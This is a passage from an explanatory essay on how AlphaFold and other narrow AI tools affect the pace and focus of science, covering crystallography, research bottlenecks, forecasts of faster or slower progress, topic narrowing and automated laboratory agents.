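AlphaFold has done this in X-ray crystallography, the most common way to find a protein's structure by experiment. Researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the structure from the resulting pattern. The pattern lacks some of the information they need, called the phases. They can recover the phases with special measurements or by starting from a model that closely resembles the protein. Using a model needs no extra experimental work, as *AlphaFold two years on* explains. Unfamiliar proteins often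 had no suitable model, but AlphaFold can now predict one.

Terwilliger, Afonine and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, tested how often a program could determine crystal structures by starting from AlphaFold's predictions. They used 215 structures that other teams had solved with special measurements, which researchers typically choose when they expect a starting model to fail. Without the phase information from those measurements, the program succeeded in 187 cases, or 87%.

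Scientists soon adopted the shortcut. Hill and Stein looked at new X-ray structures that had no close known relative and were solved using a named starting model. By early 2024, more than half of these had used a model from AlphaFold. Yet the total number of new structures hardly changed, probably because the bottleneck moved to other steps. Someone still has to produce the protein, grow the crystal and collect the X-ray data.

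Researchers may also have used the time they saved to study harder proteins. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that teams citing AlphaFold tended to work with poorer X-ray data, but their structures were as good as those other teams produced from data of similar quality. If researchers did move to harder proteins, the benefit would appear in which structures they solved instead of how many.

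A biologist who needs only a rough idea of a protein's shape can save months or years by using a prediction instead of running an experiment. Finding out what the protein does is then the slowest step. Robots or simulations might speed that up too, but another step would then limit the pace.

In science, as in Jones and Tonetti's model of the economy, most of the gain comes from removing the last few bottlenecks. A field could therefore adopt many successful AI tools and see only modest progress for years before suddenly speeding up, so slow progress today is weak evidence that progress will stay slow.

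### Forecasts of faster and slower science

To illustrate her arguments rather than make firm predictions, Grace sketched what science might look like if AI agents had little advantage over people with tools. In one sketch, tool AI does most advanced science, because the inconvenience of using a tool hardly matters on a large and important task. In another, science has a brief golden age until researchers have made the newly easy discoveries. After that, progress is "lightning fast" only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck, which excludes medicine.

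Her example of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows why brilliant thinking may not be enough. The project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the century's greatest mathematicians. Thousands of AI systems could have done much more of the thinking than one von Neumann, but someone would still have had to build the factories.

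In 2024, Dario Amodei made the much bolder prediction that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if the work AI can't speed up takes no more than a tenth of the original total time. Trials and approval take 58% of the time in the 12-year example, so trials would have to become much shorter or much more successful for medicine to advance ten times as fast.

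Amodei does discuss such bottlenecks. His forecast is also about AI far more general than AlphaFold, so even if he is right, narrow systems might not be able to do the same. Blekhman doubts the forecast and compares it to earlier hopes for technologies that did not raise productivity as predicted.

*AI in Science* takes a more moderate view, treating AI as a tool for searching very large numbers of combinations. On this view, AI helps more in biology, which has plenty of data, than in physics, where the unexpected results that might lead to a new theory are rare. It also helps more with designing things than with asking good questions. However, the paper assumes that human judgement is indispensable when data are scarce, so it can't be evidence that AI will fail to acquire such judgement.

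Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, worry that AI might even slow progress. The number of papers has long grown exponentially without a matching increase in major discoveries, partly because universities and funders reward researchers for publishing more. AI makes it easier to produce papers, including for researchers who don't understand the methods well enough to avoid errors. In a passage quoted in The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system*, they compare speeding up paper production to adding lanes to a motorway when a tollbooth is causing the delay.

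An increase in submissions can delay useful papers if all papers wait for the same reviewers. Suppose a field's reviewers can check 100 papers a month and receive 90. If AI doubles submissions to 180, the backlog grows by 80 papers every month unless reviewers spend less time on each. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026) reports that careful human checking of AI-generated papers is already creating bottlenecks and making publishing slower and more expensive.

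This shows how AI could slow science, but not that it has done so overall. Journals could use AI to help check papers, and scientists can read good work before a journal publishes it. The worry is most convincing where a bad paper takes much longer to check than to write. It hardly applies to weather forecasting, where anyone can compare a forecast with the weather a few days later.

### More papers on fewer subjects

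There is better evidence that AI changes what scientists study. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues) used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, and received 4.85 times as many citations, according to University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists.

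AI did not necessarily cause these differences. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* points out that the study found only associations. Ambitious scientists with large laboratories may publish more and also adopt AI sooner. Even if AI did cause the narrowing, much faster progress on the remaining topics might outweigh covering 5% fewer of them, unless the abandoned topics included the next important field.

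In structural biology, AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect. Sun and colleagues found that the share of experimental projects on new kinds of protein was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year before AlphaFold 2. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than if the decline had continued. The decline might have stopped anyway, but the change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold and in proteins for which it made confident predictions, so AlphaFold probably caused at least part of it.

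Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to where a tool helps most. Suppose a project on a familiar protein has an 80% chance of success and one on an obscure protein has a 10% chance. A tool that raises these to 88% and 30% makes the familiar project 1.1 times as likely to succeed and the obscure one three times as likely, so more researchers will find the obscure one worth trying. A tool that works well only where data are already plentiful draws researchers towards familiar proteins instead. Whether AI narrows science therefore depends partly on the tool, and developers could build tools for neglected subjects.

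### Agents that use narrow tools

Until recently, a person usually decided when to use a system such as AlphaFold and what to do with the result. General agents can now make some of these decisions. In his August 2026 survey, King distinguishes assistants, which help with single tasks, from agents that carry out a series of computational steps. Self-driving laboratories choose and run physical experiments within a set research area. King reserves the term "AI Scientist" for systems that also form hypotheses, test them and revise them based on the results.

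The table shows what some of these systems do and the main limits King sees.

| System | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules | People have to define the problem |
| Eve | Chooses and runs tests of possible drugs | Works only with tests and targets set up in advance |
| A-Lab | Makes and analyses inorganic materials | Can't work outside its type of material |
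| Coscientist and ChemCrow | Plan chemistry and use specialist tools or laboratory equipment | Depend on good prompts, and a bad plan can damage equipment |
| Co-Scientist and Robin | Propose and refine hypotheses in biology and medicine | Have no fully automated laboratory |

AlphaFold is still narrow when a general AI agent uses it, but the combined system is not, because the agent can do much more than predict protein structures. If such an agent chose a disease, used AlphaFold to study a protein and designed a drug, its success would be evidence that general AI, as well as narrow tools, can speed up science. A-Lab and Eve, by contrast, remain narrow even though they choose their own experiments. Narrow systems can transform science without general AI only if people or fairly simple programs can connect them well enough.

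King thinks that AI can already automate the individual parts of science and that the main problem is combining them. He also writes that no existing system matches the breadth, depth and independence of a first-rate human scientist. Current systems rarely invent new instruments or decide which problems are important. King built Adam and Eve and thinks the field is ahead of schedule for making Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, so he has no obvious reason to understate what these systems can do.

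Whether a person should connect the steps depends largely on how long each step takes. Suppose a scientist needs a day to study the latest result and choose the next experiment, while an AI chooses almost instantly. If a robotic laboratory finishes each experiment in an hour, the AI can run 25 experiments in the time the scientist takes to run one. The AI could make considerably worse choices and still learn faster. In a clinical trial that lasts three years, the scientist's day adds less than 0.1% to the total time, so it is worth waiting for the scientist even if their choice is only slightly better.

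People with narrow tools could therefore achieve most of the possible speed-up in medicine for as long as trials take years. Work that computers or robots can finish in minutes or hours can only become a hundred times faster if people spend very little time on decisions. The climate scientist's project now takes 66 minutes, and the scientist accounts for 60 of them.
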